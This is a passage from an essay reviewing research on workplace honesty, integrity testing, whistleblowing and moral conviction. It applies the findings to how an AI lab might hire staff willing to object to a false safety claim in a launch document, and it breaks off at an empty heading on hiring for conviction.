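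*A meta-analysis of the relations between personality and workplace deviance* (Pletzer, Bentvelzen and colleagues, 2019) compared the six HEXACO traits with the older Big Five model, which has no separate honesty trait. The HEXACO traits accounted for 32 percent of the variation in misconduct and the Big Five for 19 percent. Honesty-Humility had the strongest link to misconduct of any trait. A follow-up, *Comparing domain- and facet-level relations of the HEXACO personality model* (Pletzer, Oostrom and colleagues, 2020), covered 27 studies and 8,875 people and found a correlation of -.35 between Honesty-Humility and misconduct, or -.42 after correction. The correlation was -.52 for the Fairness part of the scale, which concerns avoiding fraud and corruption, but only -.25 for lack of greed, so an employer would learn more about likely misconduct from the Fairness questions.

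These studies mostly measured misconduct by questionnaire. The link with Honesty-Humility was weaker when people answered the personality and misconduct questionnaires at different times, so some of the correlation may come from their mood or self-image on the day.

### Cheating when nobody can tell

Behavioural games avoid the problem of relying on confessions. A player rolls a die in private, reports whether a particular number came up, and typically wins €5 for saying yes. Researchers can't tell whether any one person lied, but they can estimate how many did. If d is the share of players who will claim a win whatever they roll, and p is the chance of an honest win, then

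share who say yes = d + (1 − d)p

In one such study, 25 percent of players should have won honestly, but 45 percent reported winning. This implies that d, the share of players willing to lie, was about 27 percent.

Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018), in *Who lies?*, reanalysed 16 studies of this kind with 4,855 participants. They estimated that 38 percent of people one standard deviation below average on Honesty-Humility were willing to lie, compared with 15 percent of those one standard deviation above. At two standard deviations, the figures were 54 and 9 percent. The other HEXACO and Big Five traits, including conscientiousness, together added nothing useful to the prediction.

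Items on modesty predicted cheating in the game about as well as items on fraud, and the link was no weaker in studies that left at least two weeks between questionnaire and game. Both findings count against the objection that the scale predicts cheating only because it asks people whether they would cheat. *Filling in the missing pieces* (Hilbig, Thielmann and Heck, 2025) confirmed the link with 1,916 people and two tests of honesty for real money. This is the best evidence that a questionnaire can pick out people who behave honestly when lying is safe. Even so, about one in seven of the high scorers in the earlier data would apparently lie for €5.

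### Is honesty a single trait?

Sackett's slides include a quiz. Would you take $20 from a friend's wallet in a locker room, from a cash drawer or from a cash machine? Would you keep it if a shop assistant gave you too much change, or if you found it in a wallet on the street? Many people's answers would vary from case to case, which makes it doubtful that "honest" describes a person at all.

In *Studies in Deceit* (1928), Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May made the classic case that honesty is not a general trait. They gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie or steal in classrooms, at home, in party games and in athletic contests. Children who cheated in one setting were often honest in another, and the correlation between any two tests was typically only about .2. Hartshorne and May concluded that children learn separate habits for separate situations.

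Later psychologists, including Seymour Epstein and Philippe Rushton, replied that people look much more consistent when researchers add up many acts. If any two tests correlate at .2, the total over ten tests should correlate with the total over ten similar tests at

(10 × .2) / (1 + 9 × .2) = .71

So people can differ in quite stable ways even though single acts correlate only weakly with each other. Sackett adds that the situation can change how many people misbehave while character still affects which people do.

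The reply is convincing, but it helps less with predicting a single decision. On the same assumptions, a child's record on ten tests would correlate with the next single test at only .38. Even a perfect measure of general honesty would correlate with a single test at no more than .45, the square root of .2. If adults are similar, a lab could predict well how honest an engineer will be over her career and still be quite unsure how she will act on a particular occasion.

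### Faking, references and past choices

Applicants have a reason to exaggerate their honesty. Sackett reports that people told to fake can raise their scores substantially on both overt and personality-based tests. Real applicants apparently don't fake enough to make the tests useless, since the correlations of .39 and .29 that Ones and colleagues found come from people who wanted a job. Applicants do seem more guarded than existing employees, though. The corrected correlation between overt test scores and admitted misconduct was .46 among applicants and .99 among employees. A correlation of .99 between two questionnaires is hard to believe and suggests that the statistical corrections can overshoot.

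An integrity test can work reasonably well on average and still work badly for an employer who hires only the top scorers. Suppose one applicant in five fakes well enough to gain a standard deviation, and the fakers are otherwise like everyone else. If the company rejects only the lowest tenth, about 22 percent of the people it hires will be fakers. If it hires the top half, 32 percent will be, and if it hires only the top tenth, 55 percent. Fakers are probably less honest than average, which makes the problem worse. Since AI labs can choose from many applicants, they would do better to use such a test to screen out very low scorers than to rank the finalists.

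References are harder to fake because they come from someone else, and former colleagues have seen the applicant in many situations, so they can describe her usual behaviour better than a single interview can show it. In six studies with 4,261 applicants, scores on personality-based tests had a corrected correlation of .77 with records such as reference checks, police reports and interviewers' judgements. Ones and colleagues consider this an unusual mix of outcomes, but the correlation suggests that the tests measure much of what outside observers notice. A manager whose orders the applicant once refused may call her difficult, so a lab would do better to ask a colleague who was there.

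An employer can also ask applicants about times they acted honestly to their own disadvantage. Examples include a scientist who retracted her own paper after finding an error, or a salesman who lost a commission by telling a customer about a fault. Such acts are hard to fake, and other people can confirm them. The evidence for asking about them is indirect. Sackett and colleagues estimate that questionnaires about background and past experience correlate .38 with job performance when researchers score the answers by what predicted performance in earlier data, and .22 when they score them by judgement. Neither figure is about honesty. Many honest people have never had to make such a choice, so the lack of an example shouldn't count against an applicant.

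### When the employer wants the wrong thing

Almost all of this research concerns people who might wrong their employer or colleagues. Pletzer and colleagues (2020) define workplace deviance as voluntary behaviour that breaks important norms of the organisation and so harms the organisation or its members. An engineer who approves a launch document that falsely reports tests as done, because her manager wants her to, has broken no such norm and may have made the company money. A researcher using this definition could therefore record no deviance. The same researcher could count her as deviant if she told a journalist about the missing tests, because she would be breaking a confidentiality rule and harming the company.

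Some integrity tests might penalise the people a regulator would want at a lab. According to Sackett, one personality-based test measures social conformity, and another treats trouble with authority as a warning sign. Those criteria make sense for hiring cashiers who will follow the rules, but they could also count against someone who would refuse an order to mislead the public.

The dice games are closer to the engineer's situation, because signing the document would be a lie that protects the value of the engineer's own stock. People high in Honesty-Humility should be less tempted by such a lie. Heck and colleagues cite experiments in which the share of people who lie stayed fairly stable when the prize grew substantially, although no experiment offers millions of dollars. In the games, however, nobody tells the player to lie, no colleague loses money if the player is honest, and the player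 gives up only €5.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The antecedents of moral identity*, quote definitions in which Honesty-Humility involves cooperating with people one could safely exploit, while integrity includes being unwilling to violate principles whatever the consequences. Research on misconduct mostly measures whether people will give up an easy gain, not whether they will accept a heavy loss. Honesty-Humility also predicts restraint much better than initiative. Lee and colleagues found that its correlation with misconduct was -.44, but its correlation with helpful acts beyond the job description was only .13. An engineer needs only restraint to refuse to sign an inaccurate document, but she needs initiative to argue with her manager to get it corrected.

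## Are people of integrity more likely to report their employer?

Reporting an employer takes more initiative than arguing with a manager, and many people who see wrongdoing at work never report it. *The role of personality in whistleblowing* (Fischer, Thielmann and Gollwitzer, 2024) cites a survey at a military base where only 26 percent of those who had seen wrongdoing reported it, and a survey of Australian public servants where 39 percent did. If most of the people who reported were honest people, an AI lab could get more reports by hiring for honesty. Psychologists have tested this idea only a few times, with conflicting results.

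The researchers also define whistleblowing differently. Fischer and colleagues count only disclosures to outsiders, so the engineer who complains to her manager about the launch document would not qualify. Most of the other researchers count a report to anyone who could stop the wrongdoing, including a supervisor.

### Four phases of the decision

Fischer and colleagues divide the decision into four phases, which they condensed from an older six-step model. People can go through the phases in any order and return to earlier ones. For example, someone who can't think of a way to stop the wrongdoing may decide that it was never their responsibility.

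Before reporting a practice, an employee has to notice it and judge it wrong. After Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, 40 percent of Americans in one poll still found it acceptable for the government to monitor citizens' communications, so some of Snowden's colleagues may have seen nothing to report. Fischer and colleagues expect people high in Honesty-Humility to judge doubtful practices more harshly. They expect the same of people high in justice sensitivity, a tendency to notice injustice often and react to it strongly. Some people react mainly to injustices they suffer themselves, others to those they watch, profit from or commit. The engineer would commit the wrong herself by signing the false document and would profit from it through her stock, so being sensitive only to injustices against herself would help little. Safety conviction might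 also make her notice the missing tests.

She then has to take responsibility. Several people at the lab probably know about the tests, and each can leave the matter to the others. Fischer and colleagues expect conscientious and honest people to feel more of a duty to act, and people who are good at excusing themselves to feel less. Such a person might reason that the manager who wrote the document should answer for it.

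Honesty may discourage external reporting in the phase when a person chooses how to respond. A report to outsiders can protect the public but hurt colleagues and the employer, and a fair-minded person cares about all of them. Fischer and colleagues therefore expect people high in Honesty-Humility to prefer raising the matter internally, provided they think this would work about as well. An honest engineer has a good reason to start with her manager, but that reason weakens once the manager has ignored her.

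In the remaining phase, people weigh the consequences of reporting. Other people get most of the benefit, while the person who reports may lose friends, sleep or a career. Honesty-Humility should make reporting more likely here, because people who have it give more weight to the interests of others. Anxious people should be more easily put off.

Honesty should therefore make external reporting more likely in three phases and less likely in one. Fischer and colleagues derived these predictions from the definitions of the traits. A researcher who records only whether someone reported will see the net effect of all four phases.

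### A charity game and a staged study

In *Business Ethics in Organizations*, Bartuli, Djawadi and Fahr (2016) had students play managers and employees for money. Each manager could withhold money meant for a charity. The employee could report this, but reporting cost both players money. Of 111 managers, 88 withheld the donation, and 33 of their 88 employees reported them. Honesty-Humility correlated at .30 with reporting. If half of the employees scored high, this correlation corresponds to about 52 percent of high scorers reporting, compared with 23 percent of low scorers.

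Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange found almost no link in *To defy or not to defy* (2012), although their study is closer to the engineer's situation. An experimenter asked Dutch university students to write a testimonial for a sensory deprivation study that could harm its participants. The students could write it or refuse. They could also report the study to the university's ethics committee by ticking a box on a form and putting it in a mailbox. The form reminded them that researchers should protect participants from anxiety, stress and humiliation.

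Bocchiaro and colleagues excluded 11 students who had become suspicious, which left 149. Of these, 77 percent obeyed, 14 percent refused and 9 percent reported the study. When the researchers asked 138 other people what they would do, only 4 percent thought they would obey.

The correlation between Honesty-Humility and reporting was .02. None of the traits that Bocchiaro and colleagues measured differed significantly between the students who obeyed and those who refused or reported. This gives little reason to expect honest people to turn down a request like the manager's. However, the researchers had deliberately made the request ambiguous, so some of the students who obeyed may not have realised anything was wrong. Reporting only required ticking a box, which suggests that fear of the consequences was not the only thing that held people back.

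The gap between .30 and .02 may be due to chance, because the samples were small. Fischer's doctoral dissertation, *Personality and Whistleblowing* (2023), gives both results in standard deviations. Employees who reported in the charity game scored 0.64 standard deviations higher on Honesty-Humility than those who kept quiet. In the staged study, the difference between students who reported and students who obeyed was 0.03. Only about 14 students reported, so the margin of error on that difference is more than half a standard deviation in either direction. Even if honesty mattered equally in both studies, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in eleven.

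Fischer suggests another explanation: trade-offs between one's own money and other people's welfare bring out Honesty-Humility, and only the game involved such a trade-off. This could be right, but the game may also have left less doubt about whether anyone had done wrong, because a manager who withholds a donation obviously has.

### Imagined and remembered wrongs

Larger samples are easier to get if people only have to imagine the situation. In *Personality Effects on Two Types of Whistleblowing Decisions*, Fischer and Gollwitzer (2025) gave 724 people a personality questionnaire and a week later asked them to imagine being a doctor in an overcrowded hospital that cuts costs and sends patients home too early. About 88 percent said they would disclose this to someone who could act on it.

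Honesty-Humility did not clearly predict who reported. Each extra point on the five-point scale multiplied the odds of reporting by 1.30, but the margin of error ran from 0.90 to 1.88. Only about 90 people stayed silent, which made any difference hard to detect. The results gave some support for the path that the four-phase model predicts, since people high in Honesty-Humility judged the hospital's practices slightly more harshly, and people who judged them harshly were more likely to report. Together, the six HEXACO traits explained 3 percent of the variation in the decision.

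Honesty-Humility was a better predictor of where people would take their report. Each extra point multiplied the odds of choosing an internal channel over an external one by 1.57. For a person with average scores who decides to report, the chance of choosing an internal channel would rise from about 64 to 74 percent. Fischer and Gollwitzer expected Agreeableness to matter instead and had not planned to test this, so the result needs repeating.

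It does fit a study by Helzer, Cohen and Kim (2022), which Fischer summarises. Participants imagined working at a tech company and learned more about suspicious accounting over four rounds. People high in Honesty-Humility were more willing to report it to the corporate office, but neither more nor less willing to report it to outsiders such as the media.

However, preferring to report internally doesn't prove that someone is honest. Aarhus University's *Who blows the whistle on fraud?* describes research by Sebastian Oelrich and Anne Chwolka in which Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy could also make internal reporting more likely. An engineer might report a rival's false test results because she wants the rival's job, but keep quiet about her own false results.

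For the dissertation, Fischer also asked people what they had actually done about wrongdoing at work. The sample was 874 members of a German survey panel. Of the 596 who currently worked under a supervisor and answered the question, 199 had seen an illegal, immoral or illegitimate practice at work, most often discrimination, a safety violation or deception. Of the 191 who said how they had responded, 97 had reported it to someone who could act on it.

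Honesty did go with reporting here. Each extra point of Honesty-Humility multiplied the odds of having reported by 1.95, or by 1.69 after Fischer accounted for the other five traits. The first figure implies that 59 percent of people who score half a point above the average would report, compared with 42 percent of those who score half a point below it. Conscientiousness had a stronger link, with each extra point multiplying the odds by 2.22 after accounting for the other traits. Diligent people may be less inclined to leave a problem for someone else, as the four-phase model predicts.

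But people high in Honesty-Humility were also less likely to say they had seen any wrongdoing. On Fischer's figures, an employee half a point above average had about a 29 percent chance of having seen some, compared with 38 percent for one half a point below. Multiplying each figure by the chance that such an employee would report wrongdoing they had seen gives 17 percent for the more honest employee and 16 percent for the less honest one, so across the whole workforce honest people were barely more likely to have reported anything.

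Fischer suggests that honest people may see less wrongdoing because they avoid dubious employers, or because they trust their colleagues too much to look for evidence. If they avoid dubious employers, honest staff at any one lab should see about as much as their colleagues do, and the lab gets the full benefit of their greater willingness to report. If they are too trusting, the lab loses some of that benefit, because an honest engineer may assume that someone else ran the missing tests. The difference in what people saw became less certain when Fischer accounted for the other traits, so it may be small.

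Self-reports could distort these results in either direction. People who like to think of themselves as honest may remember an awkward remark to a supervisor as a report. But honest people may also be more willing to admit that they kept quiet, which would make honesty look less important than it is.

### What federal employees did

*The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) is by far the largest study of this kind. It uses a 2010 survey by the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which protects the integrity and fair treatment of the federal workforce. Of the 71,970 employees invited, 42,020 responded, and 3,770 of them said that in the past year they had personally seen, or had direct evidence of, illegal or wasteful activity at their agency.

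Dungan and colleagues classed 1,764 of the employees as whistleblowers because they had reported wrongdoing to someone with the authority to act on it. Most had told only a supervisor, a higher official or the agency's own inspector general, while 359 had gone to an outside body such as Congress or the press. Another 1,312 were inactive observers, who saw wrongdoing but did not report it. The researchers left out people who had told only friends, family or co-workers.

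They then compared the two groups on 14 factors, including job satisfaction, fear of reprisal and opinions of the agency's leaders. The best predictor was concern for others, meaning people outside one's own group. Each extra point of concern multiplied the odds of reporting by 1.32, which would raise the share who reported from 57 percent, the actual figure in this comparison, to about 64 percent. Each extra point of worry about loyalty multiplied the odds by 0.88, which would lower the share from 57 to about 54 percent.

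Neither scale measures integrity very well. The questions on concern for others are about serving the public, making a difference to society and accepting sacrifices. None is about telling the truth or keeping promises, so someone could agree with all of them and still inflate their expenses. The scale is arguably closer to the sense of duty in safety conviction than to honesty, although it doesn't concern any particular danger. The loyalty scale covers worries about harming the agency and seeming disloyal, but also worries about relations with co-workers, which people can have without feeling much loyalty.

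One of the questions on concern for others is whether respondents are "not afraid to go to bat for the rights of others", even if people ridicule them. This nearly describes whistleblowing, so someone who had already reported a manager could say yes for that reason alone. The question may account for part of the 1.32.

The timing makes this worse, because employees described their values after they had reported or kept quiet. Someone who reported has an incentive to say that they care about the public, and someone who did not may find it comforting to stress the harm to colleagues. Dungan and colleagues tried to address this in a second study of 150 employed Americans, who answered the questions about values before they knew they would be asked about whistleblowing. Concern for others and loyalty were again the best predictors, and the only significant ones. This study avoids the timing problem,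 but it measured what people said they would do in an imaginary case rather than what they had actually done.

The link with loyalty is also weaker than the link with concern for others. It became marginal when the researchers accounted for how often the wrong had happened and how much money it had cost, while the link with concern for others held up. Experiments on loyalty have also had mixed results. Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013) found that people prompted to value fairness over loyalty were more willing to report unethical behaviour in an online marketplace. Hildreth, Gino and Bazerman (2016) found that reminding group members of loyalty made them more willing to report wrongdoing, perhaps because they saw the wrongdoer as a threat to the group. An engineer who feels loyal to her lab might report the false document for the same reason.

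The kind of wrongdoing also limits what we can learn about AI labs from the survey. Sixty percent of the cases involved waste, such as badly managed programmes or payments to people who were not eligible. Only 4 percent, or about 150 cases, involved a danger to public health or safety. Concern for others may well matter more when lives are at stake, because there are identifiable people to be concerned about. Or nearly everyone may report a serious danger, whatever their values. The survey has too few such cases to test either possibility.

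### What people say they would do

Because real reports are rare and hard to observe, much of the research asks people what they would do. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, notes that researchers have struggled to get data on actual whistleblowing. People's answers may be a poor guide to what they would do, since Bocchiaro and colleagues' results with students suggest that people don't predict their own behavior well.

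Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005) pooled earlier research on both intentions to report and actual reporting. According to Fischer and colleagues, they found a correlation of only .05 between the two. For other kinds of behaviour, the usual correlation between intention and action is about .53. If half of people say they would report and half actually do, a correlation of .05 means that those who say they would are five percentage points more likely to report than those who say they wouldn't. A correlation of .53 would mean a difference of 53 points. The .05 comes from just two studies, so the true figure could be much higher. Fischer and colleagues still expect it to be lower than for most behaviour, because reporting can have such serious consequences for the person who does it.

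Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran also found that the things that predict intentions do not always predict actions. The federal survey shows how large the difference can be, since Dungan and colleagues analysed both for employees who had seen wrongdoing:

| Factor | Willingness to report in future | Having actually reported |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for others | Higher | Higher (odds × 1.32) |
| Worry about loyalty | Lower | Lower (odds × 0.88) |
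| Fear of reprisal | Lower | No clear link |
| Interest in bonuses, perks and promotion | Higher | No clear link |
| Doubt about the proof or seriousness | No clear link | Lower (odds × 0.83) |
| Belief that the agency is fair | No clear link | Higher (odds × 1.13) |

Employees who feared reprisal said they would be less likely to report, but they had reported about as often as anyone else. Doubts about the evidence had little effect on what employees said they would do, but those with doubts had reported less often. This makes sense because the wrongdoing in a hypothetical case is usually clear, while in a real one documents are often missing and a manager has an explanation. The engineer might feel sure in an interview that she would report a false safety claim, but on the night itself she would have to decide whether "outside experts tested the model" is false or merely flattering.

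Skill at moral reasoning may be an even worse guide to who will report. Dungan and colleagues cite studies in which people who scored high on tests of moral reasoning were more likely to say they would report a hypothetical wrong, but in a field experiment by Miceli, Dozier and Near (1991), high scorers were less likely to report a real one.

Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran's analysis can't settle whether honesty behaves like concern for others or like fear of reprisal, because it covered factors such as age, job level and job satisfaction but no personality traits. Fischer's two studies give a hint, since the six HEXACO traits explained about 15 percent of the variation in remembered reports, five times as much as in imagined ones. Fischer suspects that a trait has small effects in each phase of real reporting, and these add up, whereas a written scenario skips most of the process by telling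 participants about the wrong and asking for a decision. The studies also differed in language, sample and the kind of wrong involved, so this explanation is only a plausible guess. In any case, a lab would learn little by asking applicants whether they would report a dangerous shortcut, because nearly all of them would say yes and many would mean it.

### From honesty to dissent

Four studies compared the Honesty-Humility of people who did and did not report: the charity game, the staged study, the hospital scenario and the remembered cases. On a rough average weighted by precision, people who reported scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher. If half of all observers report, this is a correlation of about .15, with roughly 57 percent of high scorers and 43 percent of low scorers reporting. The average mixes real and imagined decisions, and the individual results range from almost no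 effect to a large one.

For comparison, Pletzer and colleagues found an uncorrected correlation of -.35 between Honesty-Humility and misconduct at work. So the trait seems less than half as useful for predicting who will report wrongdoing as for predicting who will commit it. An employer that hires honest people can expect noticeably less cheating but only a modest increase in dissent.

Part of the reason is probably that some honest people are too shy or accommodating to object. Fischer and colleagues cite a survey of about 500 Norwegian municipal employees in which having blown the whistle correlated .26 with Big Five Extraversion, which includes boldness, and -.05 with Agreeableness. They also mention an experiment modelled on Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, in which agreeable people were more likely to obey. A lab that wants its staff to speak up would do better to look for people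 who are not only honest but also conscientious and able to tolerate a row.

The evidence on internal objections is a little more encouraging. If the engineer is honest, she will probably go to her manager or a formal channel before she considers the attorney general, and that may be enough to get the document corrected. If it isn't, she may then go outside. In the federal survey, 272 of the 359 people who went to an outside body had also reported internally. Employees who went outside differed from those who reported only internally in how fair they thought the agency was, but not clearly in their concern for others or their loyalty. None of the personality studies followed people whose internal report had failed, so nobody knows whether honesty would then push the engineer towards the attorney general or leave her feeling that she had done her part.

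## Does strong conviction help people resist pressure?

Honesty seems to make people only a little more likely to report their employer, so conviction may explain some of the reports that honesty doesn't. Psychologists have tested whether people keep a moral opinion when everyone around them disagrees. Other researchers have studied what employees do when their employer betrays the cause that attracted them. Neither set of studies involves people with millions of dollars to lose.

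### Moral conviction and strong opinion

Skitka and colleagues measure moral conviction by asking people which of their own attitudes are moral, because the same issue can be moral for one person and practical for another. Some people's views on abortion are moral convictions, for example, while others simply want protection against an unwanted pregnancy. Opinions about AI risk probably vary in the same way.

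Skitka and colleagues contrast moral convictions with preferences, which are matters of taste, and with conventions, which hold because a group or an authority has adopted them. For example, Americans think driving on the left is wrong at home but fine in Britain. People experience a moral conviction more like a fact that is true everywhere, whatever the authorities decide. Across 21 political and social issues, moral conviction correlated at .50 with seeing one's position as objectively true.

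Two engineers could feel equally strongly that their lab should finish testing a model before launch, one because company policy requires the tests and the other because she thinks it is wrong to expose the public to a half-tested model. If a director waives the policy, only the second engineer still has a reason to object.

People can hold a strong attitude without seeing it as a moral one. *Opposing torture* (Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka, 2012) gives the example of someone who is disgusted by eating insects and finds it personally important never to do so, but doesn't think it immoral. Strength and moral conviction did overlap among the students in the study, whose moral conviction about torture correlated at .53 with the importance of the issue and .47 with certainty. A fair test of moral conviction therefore has to account for importance and certainty.

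### Disagreeing with a majority

*The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time* (Luttrell and Togans, 2020) summarises earlier research showing that attitudes people see as moral tend to endure when someone directly challenges them. At a lab, the challenge may simply be that everyone else who must approve a decision has already signed off.

*On being loud and proud* (Hornsey, Majkut and colleagues, 2003) describes experiments that simulated this kind of pressure with Australian students. The first used 205 students who supported legal recognition of gay couples. The students rated how far their support was a moral stance, then saw invented survey results in which about 85 percent of students at their university either agreed or disagreed with them. Finally, they rated how willing they were to act on their view privately, for example by voting, and publicly, for example by attending a rally.

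Students whose attitude had a weak moral basis were less willing to act privately when they thought most students disagreed with them. Those with a strong moral basis were about equally willing either way, and they were slightly more willing to act publicly when they thought they were in the minority (p = .085). A second experiment, with 110 students who wanted the government to apologise to Aboriginal Australians, found a similar result (p = .082). Either result alone could be chance, but two in the same direction are less likely to be.

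In the second experiment, moral conviction made a clear difference to how students responded to the majority only if they didn't identify strongly with their university. If this carries over to labs, conviction may do less to help engineers resist pressure when they see the company as a large part of who they are.

These experiments measured only what students said they would do. Hornsey's group later gave students a chance to act by asking whether a newspaper could print their written opinions with their full names. About a third showed some desire to be published. The students' earlier answers about speaking out predicted this only weakly, with correlations of .16 and .27 in the two experiments. Aramovich and colleagues note that the extra boldness of people in the minority appeared in their intentions but not in their behaviour.

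Conviction still helped, since students with a stronger moral basis for their views were more willing to see their names in print, even after the researchers accounted for how intensely they held those views. But among students who expected the law on euthanasia to change in their favour, those with strong moral views were less willing to publish when they thought most people disagreed with them, which is a reason for caution about relying on conviction.

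Aramovich and colleagues put students under more immediate pressure. They recruited students who opposed using methods such as waterboarding on suspected terrorists. Each student believed they were meeting four others by computer before a face-to-face discussion. The four were fictitious, and either all or all but one supported the methods. The student stated an opinion after the others, then again in private. Excluding seven students who became suspicious left 163.

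Eighty percent of the students softened their opposition. On a scale from -3 (strongly oppose) to +3 (strongly support), the average moved from -2.28 to -0.20, which is almost neutral. The experiment had no comparison group without a majority, so some of this movement might have happened anyway, because all the students began opposed and many had little room to become more opposed. But random drift is unlikely to account for most of a two-point change.

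The private answers averaged -0.23, almost the same as the public ones, so most students apparently believed what they said in public. The engineer's colleagues might likewise change both what she believes about the missing tests and what she is willing to say.

Students with stronger convictions gave way to pressure less. Each extra point on the five-point conviction scale reduced the shift by 0.32 points, after accounting for certainty, importance and religious conviction. This implies that a student one standard deviation above average in conviction would shift by about 1.8 points, compared with 2.4 for a student one standard deviation below. Conviction explained only an extra 2 percent of the variation in what students told the group.

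Having an ally made a larger difference. When one of the other four slightly opposed torture, the student shifted 0.86 points less, about the same reduction as 2.7 extra points of conviction would produce. The ally helped students with weak and strong convictions about equally. A lab that wants people to hold out against a majority might therefore gain more by making sure nobody has to object alone than by hiring people with stronger convictions.

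A more recent study by Fedorov (2025) found that 34 percent of participants conformed markedly to other people's answers on moral dilemmas. The personality traits Fedorov measured didn't predict who would conform, which suggests that general traits may offer little protection against pressure. The study didn't test conviction about the particular dilemmas, so it gives no reason to doubt that conviction helps.

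### From opinion to action

People with moral convictions also seem less inclined to defer to authority. Skitka and colleagues describe research on a 2006 US Supreme Court case about physician-assisted suicide. The strength of people's moral convictions was a better predictor of whether they accepted the ruling than their earlier opinion of the court's legitimacy. But for an engineer, refusing an instruction from the manager who decides their bonus is much harder than rejecting a ruling in a survey.

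There is better evidence that conviction leads people to act when they risk little. In a pooled analysis of 39,085 cases, cited by Skitka and colleagues, people with stronger moral convictions about a cause or candidate were more likely to vote or take part in activism. In Hungary, people with stronger convictions about the refugee crisis volunteered more, for example by working in shelters and collecting donations. Volunteering takes time and effort but rarely puts a career at risk.

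Three studies of campus disputes, including a strike by graduate assistants, suggest why conviction leads to action. People with stronger moral convictions felt more obliged to take a stand, and this sense of obligation, rather than a belief that joining would make a difference, explained their greater intention to join in. This could matter at a lab, where an engineer who expects a launch to go ahead whatever she does still has a reason to object if she feels obliged to. The studies measured only intentions, though.

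### When part of the pay is a cause

Conviction can also change what an employee thinks her employer owes her. Researchers use the term psychological contract for the promises, often unwritten, that employees believe they and their employer have made to each other. Most research on these contracts covers pay or job security. Thompson and Bunderson's *Violations of principle* (2003) added "ideological currency", the employer's commitment to a cause that the employee values.

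Suppose the engineer turned down a higher salary elsewhere because her lab promised to put safety first. If the lab breaks that promise, her salary stays the same and the public bears the danger, but the lab has still cheated her of part of what she was working for. Thompson and Bunderson treat this as a breach of contract, and employees may respond by dissenting or leaving even though they have lost nothing material.

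Integrity could produce the same reaction, because honest people object to broken promises in general. A researcher could tell the two apart by comparing reactions to different broken promises. An engineer with safety conviction but little general integrity would probably mind a broken promise about testing much more than one about a colleague's bonus.

Later studies support the idea that employees care about an employer's promises to serve a cause. *Ideological currency in psychological contracts* (2011), a study of Dutch middle managers in education, found that how well an employer had kept these promises helped explain how much the managers felt they owed the employer, even after accounting for other kinds of promises. Bunderson argues in *How work ideologies shape the psychological contracts of professional employees* that doctors respond differently depending on whether their employer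 has broken professional or administrative obligations.

The evidence on what employees do about a betrayal is weaker. *Impact, Interrupted* (Nielsen, Sharma and Goering, 2025) studied 1,491 graduates of an American university, out of 72,549 invited. Those who thought their employer was preventing them from doing more good were more likely to say that it had broken its promises to its cause. People who reported broken promises praised their employer less, according to co-workers, and admitted to more slacking.

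A year later, 114 of the 786 people the researchers could trace had quit by choice. Feeling held back from doing good correlated at .13 with quitting, which implies that about 19 percent of people one standard deviation above average on this feeling quit, compared with 10 percent of those one standard deviation below. But the sense of a broken promise did not directly predict quitting once the researchers accounted for the other factors, and had only a very small indirect link to it, through slacking.

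Deng, Coyle-Shapiro and colleagues (2022), in *Serving the cause when my organization does not*, looked for a more constructive response among 362 doctors and nurses at a large Chinese hospital. Staff who thought the hospital had betrayed its medical ideals brooded on this more, especially if they identified strongly with their profession. Those who brooded more also tended to reflect more on their own values, and those who reflected more did slightly more for patients, such as staying late, according to their supervisors.

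Even among staff who identified strongly with their profession, an extra point of perceived betrayal led through these steps to a gain of only 0.005 points on a five-point scale of extra service. The hospital was also a weak test, because most staff saw little betrayal, rating it 1.65 out of 5 on average. At a lab, the equivalent response would be to run better tests on the next model, which would be useful but leave the false launch document uncorrected.

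Neither study measured whether anyone objected or reported the employer, so neither shows whether broken promises to a cause lead to dissent. Nielsen and colleagues' measure of slacking includes failing to follow the boss's instructions, so it could count a refusal to approve the false document as misconduct.

### Lessons from accident prevention

Research on accidents at work comes closer to comparing specific motivation with broad character. *Workplace safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) pooled studies of what predicts safe behaviour, such as following safety procedures. Safe behaviour was most strongly linked to knowledge about safety and motivation to work safely, and less strongly to broad traits such as conscientiousness. This fits the idea that specific attitudes best predict specific acts. Accidents and injuries were most strongly linked to the work group's safety climate,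 meaning how much priority its members think safety gets.

*A meta-analysis of personality and workplace safety* (Beus, Dhanani and McCord, 2015) found that agreeable and conscientious people behaved more safely. Perceptions of the safety climate explained more of the differences in behaviour than personality did, but personality explained some differences that those perceptions did not.

These findings favour safety conviction over general integrity, but only weakly. Neither analysis shows how well integrity would have done, because conscientiousness is different from honesty. Motivation to work safely is also different from safety conviction. A roofer who clips on a harness is protecting his own life and usually doing what his employer officially wants, whereas an engineer who objects to a launch is mainly protecting strangers and may have to defy her employer.

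Agreeableness seems to help people work safely, perhaps because agreeable people cooperate with colleagues and follow procedures. But at a lab, the same habits may lead someone to sign a false safety statement when a manager asks for it.

Accident prevention also involves many routine acts, so workers get practice and quick feedback. Someone at a lab may face only one or two serious conflicts with a manager over a career, and may never learn whether the danger was real.

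### Knowing enough to object

The accident research points to the importance of knowledge, which both sides of the comparison can overlook. In the four-phase model of whistleblowing, a person has to notice a problem before deciding what to do about it. An engineer could be terrified of engineered pandemics and still approve the launch document because she doesn't know that four days is too short for a serious test of biological risks.

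The chance that someone objects to a problem is the chance that they notice it multiplied by the chance that they object once they have noticed. Suppose a testing expert with little conviction notices 80 percent of flaws and objects to 30 percent of those she notices. She would object to 24 percent of all flaws. A colleague with strong conviction who notices only 20 percent of flaws, but objects to 60 percent of those, would object to 12 percent. If training helped the colleague notice 60 percent of flaws, she would object to 36 percent.

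Conviction and knowledge are probably correlated, because people who worry about a danger tend to read about it. A researcher using a survey could therefore attribute objections to conviction when they came from expertise. To separate the two, the researcher could give all staff the same plain explanation of what was missing from the tests. If convinced staff still objected more often, better knowledge of testing would be a less likely explanation.

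Knowledge can also rightly lead someone to object less. An expert may know that the missing tests would add little because they repeat earlier ones. Someone who knows less could mistake her calm for a lack of conviction.

Teaching people about a danger doesn't necessarily make them feel a duty to prevent it. Skitka and colleagues reviewed studies that followed people over time or tried to change their attitudes, and found that emotions predicted increases in moral conviction more reliably than beliefs about harm did. A course on biological risk might therefore help staff spot bad tests without making them more willing to confront a manager.

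### Hiring for conviction

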